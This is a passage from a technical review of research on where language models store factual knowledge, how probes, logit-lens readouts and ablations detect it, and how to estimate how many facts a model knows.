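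The same work included an early version of the candidate experiment. A probe picked one of 30 sampled answers to each question, which improved accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some categories of error, where the model mostly gave one wrong answer, alternated between two answers or gave many different ones. The gains are somewhat inflated by how the categories are defined. A question counts as "mostly wrong" only if the model usually gets it wrong, so the greedy answers score very low in that category. The probe added little on questions that the model mostly got right.

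Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, offers a possible explanation for the part that does carry over. When asked, a model usually judges correct answers to be correct, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting the model's judgement. Lu separated the two by collecting correct answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions about film actors.

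Lu fitted a direction in the hidden states using only correct and wrong answers from one subject, then applied it to conflicting cases from the other, in which the model endorsed a wrong answer and rejected the correct one. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers above the correct ones. Across subjects, it therefore tracked the model's endorsements more closely than correctness. The conflicting cases are a selected group, and Lu does not estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

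This is a problem for the idea of a general truth detector, but less of one for hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it. P(True) measures the model's judgement of an answer. If their probe only read that judgement, it should rank answers about as well as P(True), but it ranked them better in all twelve combinations. The extra information it uses may not transfer.

### Another model's hidden states

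Another control replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model. If Llama's hidden states predict Gemma's mistakes as well as Gemma's own do, the probe is detecting how hard the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using probes that predicted from the hidden states for a question whether the model would answer it correctly.

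On the full test sets, another model's hidden states usually predicted a model's mistakes about as well as its own did. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict Gemma's mistakes by predicting Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage for mathematics.

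The result supports the view that hidden states contain information about a particular model's factual memory. The advantage is small, though, and it is in predicting whether the model will answer correctly, not which candidate is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the answer is true. If so, a wrong answer that comes from real but misapplied knowledge should be hard to detect. "BMW" for the Volvo B58 is such an answer. Gemma's probe ranked it second from last, but one example can't settle the question. Scoring Gemma's candidates with a probe on Llama's hidden states would be a more direct test.

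### Whether the output already holds the answer

Villuri and colleagues make the most direct criticism of hidden knowledge so far. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their test items, half of which were false, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The model scored "yes" too high throughout, but its margin over "no" was larger for true conclusions than for false ones. Comparing the probe with the model's accuracy therefore exaggerates how much knowledge is hidden.

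Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of argument not used to choose it. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In larger models, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank from 0.076 to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output.

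Villuri and colleagues' threshold explanation does not apply to the gap in K, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a threshold does not change. In addition, P(True) is calculated from the output scores of two opposing replies, so it already uses the information they say others overlook. The probe's small lead in their larger models is a more serious challenge, but those models' output scores had an AUC of about 0.98, which left the probe almost no room to do better. They tested synthetic logic and navigation puzzles, not factual recall.

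A stronger output score might still close the gap. Gekhman and colleagues didn't train any of their three output scores on correct and wrong answers, but they trained the probe on such answers to 2,000 questions. There is reason to think that training would help an output score too. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that process images whether a particular object was in a picture, and trained linear probes on the highest output scores for the first word of the reply. From these scores alone, the probes could reliably predict properties of the object that the question hadn't mentioned, such as its material.

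A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the same 2,000 questions as the probe, using the model's top output scores after it has read a question and a candidate answer. If that classifier matched the probe's K, the knowledge would not count as hidden, because the definition requires the probe to outperform every scorer based on output probabilities, including trained ones.

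## Finding what the late layers do to a correct answer

A readout can show that layer 24 ranked the right city first and that the output ranked a wrong one first, but it can't show why. There are four main explanations:

- The late layers specialise in the model's training task, which pushes factual answers down whatever the question is.
- Particular components lower the right answer's score. A component can be a feed-forward block or an attention head, one of several units in an attention block that each gather information from other positions.
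- A wrong answer gains more than the right one, which falls in rank although no layer has erased it.
- Something misleading in the prompt overrides the right answer.

### Ranks, scores and probabilities

The first three explanations can all produce a lost fact, but they change the scores in different ways. In this invented example, a score of 0 is the average over the whole vocabulary:

| | Right city | Wrong city | "the" |
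|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, in all three cases | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Output, if a component lowers the right answer | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Output, if the wrong answer gains more | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| Output, if the late layers favour common words | 9 | 7 | 11 |

When the wrong answer's score rises more, the right city's probability among these three words falls from 88% to 5%, even though its own score rises by 1 point. So a fall in probability doesn't mean that anything lowered the right answer's score.

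The scores need a reference point too, because adding the same number to every word's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Compared with the average of the two cities, the right one goes from 1 point above to 1.5 points below in that same row, which looks like suppression. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, use the average over the vocabulary when they measure a component's effect:

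$$\pi(y) = z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} z_v$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of word $y$ and $V$ is the number of words.

A misleading prompt could produce any of these patterns. Researchers can identify this cause by removing the misleading text and checking whether the right answer comes back.

### Removing, skipping and copying

Scores describe what changed between two layers. To find the cause, researchers intervene in the network and watch the output. The most common intervention is to remove a component:

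1. Run the question and record the scores of the right answer and its strongest rival.
2. Run it again, but replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over other questions.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the scores.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen components of the same kind.

Replacing a component's output with its average is usually safer than replacing it with zero. If an attention head adds 3 points to every city's score on every question, zeroing it also removes those 3 points, and the later layers receive a hidden state unlike any that occurred in training. Lv and colleagues average over questions about other countries, which removes the information about one country but keeps whatever the component does for capitals in general.

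Another option is to skip only the late attention blocks, or only the late feed-forward blocks, which provides evidence that the logit lens doesn't. Skipping all the late layers is equivalent to using the lens. In a model whose layers add to a running total, both mean setting the output of every layer after layer 24 to zero and applying the output head. A right answer from skipping all the late layers therefore adds no evidence to a right answer from the lens.

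Researchers can also copy a hidden state from a successful run into a failing one and then run the remaining layers, as in Ruscio and Thompson's transplants. They can also copy a state within a single run. If pasting the layer 24 state into the input of layer 30 restores the answer, then layers 25 to 29 caused the loss, and the last few layers can still express the answer.

All these tests can mislead because other components may react to the change. A component that matters can seem unimportant if a backup component takes over when it is removed.

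### A last layer that lowers confidence

Lv and colleagues give the most detailed account of a late drop. They tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 15 countries in 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They found that attention heads first copy "France" to the last position, a feed-forward block strengthens that signal, and a later feed-forward block then turns the hidden state from "France" towards "Paris". The probability of "Paris" then drops sharply in the last two layers.

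Lv and colleagues attribute the drop in the last layer to two causes. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt and retrieve very common tokens, such as "and" or a full stop, which dilutes the answer. The feed-forward block then adds a vector that points towards an average of words weighted by their frequency in the training text. When they blocked the heads' attention to the first token and subtracted that vector, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

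Lowering confidence is a good candidate for what the late layers specialise in, because it helps in training. The penalty for each word is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives a wrong word a probability of 99.9%, the penalty is at least about 10 bits, but at 90% it can be as low as 3.3 bits. If the word is right, the penalty at 90% is only 0.15 bits higher than at 99.9%.

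The vector also doesn't depend on the answer. Lv and colleagues estimated it as the constant part of the block's output over all the capital questions, so subtracting it can't add the information that Paris is the capital of France. The rise is therefore better evidence than a rise from an edit that uses the correct answers.

But the correct answer can lose probability and still rank first. Lv and colleagues point out that in earlier work, which tracked ranks with one worked example in the prompt, the right answer stayed on top through the final layers. They still saw its probability fall in those layers, though less when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, GPT-2 small often predicted a safe continuation such as "not", as in "The capital of France is not". A strict P@1 count would record this as a lost fact, although the model hasn't named a wrong capital. Some of these losses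 therefore result from the question format.

The evidence is also narrow. Lv and colleagues found the drop in models up to LLaMA 2 7B, but they could test the link with average words only in the GPT-2 family, and they call this part of their explanation anecdotal. In newer models, Ruscio and Thompson found that removing the direction associated with word frequency corrected very few wrong answers. A general pull towards common words probably lowers a model's confidence more often than it changes its answer.

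The main evidence for specialisation in BERT is that some fine-tuned versions lose many more relation types than the original. Neither that comparison nor the GPT-2 result shows that late layers discard facts to make room for something else, which is the form of specialisation Wallat and colleagues proposed.

### Suppressing answers already given

Sometimes a late layer should suppress a correct answer. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. After "1. Beijing 2. Shanghai 3.", the next answer should be a different Chinese city.

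Yan and Jia found that models listing three cities in a country raise the scores of all three at each step and then lower the scores of those already given, rather than retrieving only new cities. They applied the output head to what each attention and feed-forward block added at the last position. In the middle layers, attention mostly brought in the country's name. From there to the later layers, feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all three cities, including those already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, both kinds of block lowered the scores of the earlier answers.

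To find out where the lowering came from, they separated each attention head's output by the tokens it had read. For a set of tokens $T$, such as those spelling "Beijing", the contribution of one attention head is

$$\sum_{j \in T} p_j\, W_O v_j$$

where $p_j$ is how much attention token $j$ receives, $v_j$ is the vector read from it, and $W_O$ turns the result into an addition to the hidden state. In the late layers, the part that came from "Beijing" lowered the score of "Beijing". Yan and Jia then blocked attention to the earlier answers and measured how the feed-forward blocks responded. With attention in place, these blocks had amplified the suppression, but they had also used the earlier answers to raise new ones.

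Someone who counted "Beijing" as correct at every step would record a loss at the third, even though the model was doing what the prompt asked.

The experiment can't show that suppression causes factual errors, because Yan and Jia kept only lists in which all three answers were right. For songs, that left LLaMA with 261 of 2,077 artists. To test whether suppression can cause an error, a researcher could ask a single-answer question and put the right answer earlier in the prompt, perhaps in a worked example. If the model then gets the question wrong, but gets it right when the researcher blocks attention to the earlier mention, suppression is the likely cause.

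Yan and Jia also found that in the very last layers, both kinds of block raised the answers again, especially the new ones. This seems to conflict with the universal last-layer suppression that Lv and colleagues describe, though both could be right, since one result concerns scores and the other probabilities. When Yan and Jia prevented the last position from attending to itself, late feed-forward blocks raised the answers more than before, apparently to compensate.

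A component's overall effect can also mislead. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found two late attention heads that seemed to suppress the correct capital. Blocking them mostly raised the score of the country's name and barely raised the capital's.

### When a rival is too strong

A model can rank a wrong answer first because the right one has unusually little support or because the wrong one has unusually much. In Ruscio and Thompson's edits, raising the right token's support to the level it usually has when the model answers correctly fixed far more failures than lowering the winning wrong token's support. Weak support for the right answer therefore seems to be the more common problem in their eight main models.

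However, in 7% to 16% of failures in those models, the original rival still beat the right token even after the latter had received its typical support. In the Qwen3 models, this share ranged from 51% at 0.6 billion parameters to 14% at 14 billion, so strong rivals matter much more in some models than in others.

Strong rival tokens may also matter more for lost facts than for other errors. Ruscio and Thompson compared readable and unreadable failures in Qwen3 in which the right token trailed by about the same amount. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rival stayed ahead after the edit in 50% of the readable failures and 20% of the unreadable ones. The share was also higher for readable failures in the other four Qwen3 models. Ruscio and Thompson caution that this doesn't establish stronger rivals as the cause. The edit also measures only the state at the output, where weak support for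 the right token could mean that a late layer reduced that support or that no layer ever raised it much.

It isn't clear that the late layers are the main cause of the loss. When Ruscio and Thompson copied block outputs from a successful wording of a question into a failing one, outputs from the middle of the network restored the correct first token in 39% to 74% of cases, compared with 21% to 45% for early ones. An earlier version of their paper attributed the problem to the late layers, but they withdrew that conclusion after correcting their method.

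### Misleading examples in the prompt

The clearest case of late layers overriding a better answer comes from classification. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models labelled examples followed by a new item to label. The labels were all correct in one condition and consistently wrong in another, where every vegetable might be labelled "sport".

Through roughly the first half of the layers in GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was about the same with right labels as with wrong ones. The two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. Accuracy then kept rising with right labels and fell with wrong ones.

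Halawi and colleagues then removed different parts of the later layers. These are average accuracies in percent over 14 datasets, adjusted for each model's general preference for certain labels:

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | Without late attention | Without late feed-forward blocks | Without any late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
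| GPT-J | Right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | Wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention alone helps as much as skipping the late layers entirely, while removing the feed-forward blocks has almost no effect. So late attention carries the wrong labels forward. This explanation is much less convincing for GPT-NeoX, where no change with wrong labels exceeds the standard error of about 1.5 points.

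The researchers narrowed GPT-J's problem down to individual attention heads. Using one toy dataset, they picked the five heads that attended most consistently to the labels of earlier items from the same class. Removing these five cut the accuracy gap between right and wrong labels by an average of 39% on the other datasets, while removing five random heads barely reduced it. On the toy data, the five heads raised the wrong label by an average of 6.5 points more than the right one. The wrong label therefore competes with the right one, and its support comes from the prompt.

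A model that sees forty vegetables labelled "sport" is arguably right to call the next one "sport". Halawi and colleagues partly address this objection with film reviews. When they replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the intermediate layers did no better than chance, so those layers must have been using the meaning of the real labels and not just the pattern in the examples. Whether the final answer counts as a mistake still depends on what the user wanted.

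These are older models, and none of the tasks tests factual recall. Misleading examples also can't explain the losses in BERT, because a LAMA question is a single sentence with no examples.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe may find information that the rest of the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for this by erasing the information and checking whether the model's predictions change:

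1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does more than a point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned hidden states on and measure how well the model predicts words.

If the rows of $W$ are the classifier's weight vectors, and none is redundant, the removal step is

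$$h' = \big(I - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W\big)\,h$$

After this step, $Wh' = 0$, so that classifier can no longer detect the property. One control removes the same number of random directions. Another restores the erased property and retrains the output step to check whether the erasure also removed other information.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT-base's last layer. These are their results at the mask token, in percent:

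| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Grammatical role (41 types) | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |

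The probe detects the start of a phrase well, yet erasing that information hardly affects BERT's predictions. Erasing part of speech, which the probe also detects, ruins them. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on a property. The result for grammatical role is uninformative because the procedure removed 820 directions from a BERT-base hidden state, which has only 768 dimensions, so nothing remained.

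The same problem arises with facts. Each round removes about as many directions as the property has values, so erasing "which of 100 cities" would remove every direction in BERT's hidden state in eight rounds. Erasing only the direction of one answer, as Ruscio and Thompson did, is more practical.

A lost fact also needs a different outcome measure. The model's answer is already wrong, so erasing the right one at layer 9 can't make accuracy worse, and researchers have to measure the right answer's final score instead. They should also allow for what passes straight through. If erasing a direction at layer 20 removes 2 points from the running total and the final score falls by 3, later layers were probably building on that signal. If the final score falls by exactly 2, they may have ignored it. (Rescaling before the output head makes this comparison approximate.)

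### Assigning a fact to a layer

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give reasons not to say that a model "has" a fact at layer 20 and drops it at layer 28. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts it answered correctly, to find which layers had to process the subject's name.

For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the correct answer is "German", the researchers first looked for the layer by which the model had finished processing the name. They copied the name's hidden state after a given layer into all the later layers, and found the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German". That layer was 4.6 on average in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen.

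Then they looked for layers they could skip. They fed the name's starting vector directly into a later layer, and filled the skipped layers with hidden states from the same question about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary for the answer. They then repeated this from the later layer, each time skipping as many layers as possible.

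Most facts needed several layers, and these were often not adjacent. A third of the sequences in LLaMA and over three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues let the search run beyond the usual end point, they found a different working sequence for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives ended much deeper, on average at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the beginning of one sequence also worked with the end of the other.

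A lens at the last position shows when the answer becomes readable there, which can be many layers after the model has finished processing the subject, so a layer-by-layer readout doesn't locate the fact. If the answer stops being readable at the last position, the information may still be available at the subject's position.

Redundancy also weakens removal tests. If the answer survives the removal of layer 6, that layer may still help produce it in a normal run, with another sequence of layers taking over only when layer 6 is missing. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model uses the deeper sequences when nobody intervenes. The depth they found also depends on the method. When they filled the skipped layers with earlier states of the same name instead of states from Bill Gates, the alternative sequences in LLaMA ended at about layer 18 rather than 14. They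 studied only correct answers, so it is still unknown whether failed recall uses similar sequences.

### Recovery by contrasting layers

If the late layers regularly turned correct answers into wrong ones, a decoding method that used earlier layers should be able to recover many of them without knowing which answers are right. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a well-known method that compares layers when choosing each word, but it is based on the opposite assumption, that facts emerge in the late layers.

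DoLa applies the output head to the last layer $N$ and to a set of earlier ones. It picks the earlier layer $M$ whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each word $x$ then gets the score

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge 0.1 \,\max_w q_N(w) \\[1ex] -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

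where $q_N$ and $q_M$ are the two layers' probabilities. The condition keeps very unlikely words from winning just because their tiny probability has grown. DoLa thus favours words that gained between the two layers, which helps with one kind of error and harms another. Suppose the question is the capital of Washington State:

| Case | Word | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
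| The right answer arrives late | Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| | Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| The right answer is lost | Olympia | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| | Seattle | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

Ordinary decoding picks Seattle both times. DoLa corrects the first error but makes the second worse. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the best comparison layers for LLaMA 7B were in the upper half of the network, where an answer that is later lost is most likely to have been readable.

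Chuang and colleagues tested the first LLaMA models. These are the results in percent, without and with DoLa:

| Model | TruthfulQA: top option is true | TruthfulQA: probability on true options | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | TruthfulQA: written answer is true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
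| LLaMA 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

(FACTOR tests whether a model prefers a true continuation of a passage to false ones.)

The gains depend heavily on the measure. The measure closest to P@1, the share of questions on which the top option is true, hardly changes except in the smallest model. The probability on true options rises by 13 to 23 points, probably in large part because contrasting layers redistributes probability among the options without changing which one ranks first. For written answers, much of the gain comes from answering more often. With DoLa, LLaMA 33B declined to answer 8.2% of questions instead of 38.1%, and the share of its answers that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

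These results date from 2023 and may not hold for current models. They also can't measure lost knowledge, because DoLa can fail whether a model loses many facts or none, and a gain from DoLa is evidence only that some right answers were still becoming more probable at the output.

A more direct test would put both possibilities into one formula:

$$\log q_N(x) + \beta \log q_M(x)$$

Ordinary decoding has $\beta = 0$ and DoLa has $\beta = -1$. A positive $\beta$ gives weight to what the earlier layer favoured, so it could bring back lost facts. Testing several values of $\beta$ on the same questions would show which type of error is more common, as long as the researcher uses separate questions to choose $\beta$ and the layer.

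A small net gain from such a method would still be ambiguous. If it repaired 20 answers in 1,000 and spoiled 18, accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, even though the earlier layer had held 20 correct answers that the model failed to give. Skipping GPT-J's late layers involves a similar tradeoff, raising accuracy by 10 points when the examples are wrong and lowering it by 1.5 when they are right. Researchers should therefore report repaired and spoiled answers separately. The number of repaired answers is a lower bound on how many the method can recover.

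## Estimating how much a model knows in total

BERT's layers together answer more T-REx questions than its last layer does. This result applies only to 34,017 facts, one sentence template for each relation type and one set of trained heads, so it doesn't show how much more BERT knows overall than its last layer reveals.

### Three different totals

"Total knowledge", like "know", can mean the facts a model states, the facts some readout can recover, or the facts its weights hold.

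A readout misses some stored facts and gets others right without the model having stored them, for example by guessing. If $R$ is the number of facts recovered, $m$ the number of stored facts missed, and $g$ the number of right answers that don't come from a stored fact, then

$$\text{facts stored} = R + m - g$$

Suppose the readouts recover 350 of 1,000 facts, but 60 of those are guesses. If the readouts also miss 200 stored facts, the weights hold 350 − 60 + 200 = 490. If they miss only 20, the weights hold 310, fewer than the 350 recovered. So a probe total is a lower bound on stored facts only when the number of missed facts, $m$, is at least as large as the number of guesses, $g$. Nobody has measured either number for BERT.

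### The correction for BERT on T-REx

Wallat and colleagues report a last-layer P@1 of 29% on T-REx and say that the last layer loses 18% of the knowledge. If the 18% is a share of the pooled total $T$, the last layer has the other 82%:

$$0.82\,T = 0.29 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 0.354$$

That is about 12,000 of the 34,017 facts, compared with 9,900 at the last layer.

But the 18% fits the published scores better as a gain over the last layer's score than as a share of the total. The published pooled total of 34% gives about 11,600 facts (11,400 to 11,700 allowing for rounding), while an 18% share of the total implies 11,800 to 12,300. The lower figure is probably closer, because we can calculate it without guessing what the 18% is a percentage of.

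Both figures also treat an average over relation types as an average over facts. Suppose the model scores 21.5% on each of 33 types with 1,000 facts each, and 60% on each of eight types with 125 facts each. The average over types is 29%, but the model answers only 7,700 of the 34,000 facts, or 22.6%. T-REx is probably much less uneven than this. Still, counting the facts with the released code would be better than multiplying an average.

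### Why a probe total can be too low

The most obvious reason is that the test asks for each fact in only one way. With OptiPrompt's trained prompts, BERT answered about 2,000 more of the hard-to-guess T-REx facts than with handwritten templates. That is about as many as the whole correction for layers adds, and it came from the last layer alone. (Some of the gain may still come from patterns that the prompts learned.)

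The estimate also depends on the language of the questions. Wallat and colleagues cite tests in which a multilingual BERT came close to the English BERT in English, Spanish and French but did much worse in languages such as Japanese and Thai. Testing the same model only in Thai would therefore give a lower total than testing it in English.

A head may also fail to read a fact that the hidden state contains, and T-REx leaves out every fact whose answer is longer than one token.

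### Why it can be too high

A model can correctly answer questions about things it has never encountered. In *LUMOS*, Ye and colleagues gave OLMo 2 multiple-choice questions about events after the model's release. They first dropped every question that any of three model sizes answered correctly without options in 11 attempts. The models could not have stored these facts, and random guessing would score 25%. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33% to 34% and the 32-billion-parameter model about 44%, presumably because they could rule out implausible options.

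A simple correction allows for this. If a model has usable knowledge of a share $x$ of the facts and guesses correctly on a share $\gamma$ of the rest, its accuracy is $a = x + (1-x)\gamma$, so

$$x = \frac{a-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.6% on questions about entities that appear exactly once in the training text. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 38% if the guessing rate is 25%, or to 31% if the rate is 33%. These figures are only illustrative, because the questions about later events differ in subject and difficulty, but they show how far 53.6% might be from the share of facts the model has learned.

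Ye and colleagues compare this 54% with a probe score of 84% and conclude that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express. The probe score measures how well hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers, so the 30-point difference is not a share of hidden facts. Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their metrics are not directly comparable. The probe also scored 61% to 64% on the questions about later events.

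A pessimistic count of the T-REx facts BERT knows would include only the hard ones. With handwritten templates, the last layer answers about 5,700 of these and about 4,400 of the easy ones. BERT surely knows some of the easy facts, so 5,700 is too low an estimate of what it can state, but 9,900 may well be too high.

Reading twelve layers gives more chances to get an answer right by luck, and some answers can come from a trained head rather than from BERT. Without controls for these effects, the claim that "BERT knows at least 12,000 of these facts" is too strong.

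### The facts that nobody asked about

No correction to a score on T-REx gives the total for all facts. Wallat and colleagues point out that English Wikipedia has over 6 million articles, while the LAMA questions cover about 52,000 facts. A wider estimate needs a defined population of facts, divided into groups by how well known they are:

$$\text{estimated total} = \sum_s N_s\, p_s$$

where $N_s$ is the number of facts in group $s$ and $p_s$ is the share of a random sample from that group that the model knows.

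Suppose there are 1,000 famous facts and a million obscure ones, and a model knows 90% of the first group and 1% of the second. It knows 10,900 facts, or 1.1% of the total. It would score 45.5% on a test with equal numbers of facts from each group.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a test of this kind, with 1,400 questions divided equally among seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it, with a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction. This is a reasonable use of the score, but a score of 50% wouldn't mean that a model knows half of all facts.

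Writing hard questions is also difficult. When Li had GPT-5 generate questions, about 82% fell into the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty specified in the prompt. A test written entirely by a language model will therefore tend to overestimate how much other models know.

### Repeated sampling and reasoning

Testers can also find unexpressed facts without reading hidden states, by sampling many answers to a question or letting the model reason before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights.

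They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from templates. For each question they drew 100 answers and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. With $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

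averaged over the questions. A question with one correct answer in 100 contributes 0.01 to pass@1, 0.1 to pass@10 and 1 to pass@100.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. If reasoning had only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, the gap should have narrowed with more samples.

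Most of these questions don't call for reasoning in the usual sense. About 90% of those in SimpleQA Verified need only one fact, and the more complex ones showed no clear sign of benefiting more. Gekhman and colleagues therefore looked for other explanations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. These are the accuracies for a single answer, in percent:

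| Condition | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Meaningless text produced most of the gain for a single answer. Writing "Let me think." once helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation itself seems to matter. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

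Filler did not match real reasoning at any value of $k$ tested. The content of the reasoning also helps, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k.

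These experiments are good evidence that a count of direct answers misses facts a model has stored. They are weaker evidence for any particular total, because pass@100, like a total pooled over layers, can count lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model knows only that an event happened in one of 20 years and picks among them at random. A single answer is right 5% of the time, but 100 answers will almost certainly include the right year ($1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$). Questions about events after the model's training would show how often this happens.

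Sampling can also miss facts. *Inside-Out* found questions for which a probe ranked the true answer first, but none of 1,000 samples contained it. Different methods will often find the same facts, so adding their totals would count some facts more than once. If reading the layers recovers 350 facts and sampling recovers 400, with 330 found by both, the combined total is 420.

### Missing facts or failed recall

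Calderon and colleagues tried to measure directly how many wrong answers come from facts that a model has stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can produce it when given the text that leads up to it, which is about 116 words long on average. They count it as known if the model answers all four questions about it without that text.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share encoded but not recalled generally grew with model size, reaching as much as 40% without reasoning.

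When the strongest models failed to recall a rare fact directly, they had usually encoded it. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of facts from little-read pages, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

But part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the rules for counting. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Then 99.75% of facts count as encoded and only 81% as known, although no test is harder than any other. Results on real questions about the same fact are surely correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but Calderon and colleagues' figures don't show how much smaller. Comparing the average success rates on the two kinds of test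 would remove the effect.

Other evidence suggests that the encoding test detects something real. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that weren't encoded. Models were also worse at producing the answer when a question reversed the subject and object, but no worse at picking it from a list, which fits a failure of recall better than a missing fact.

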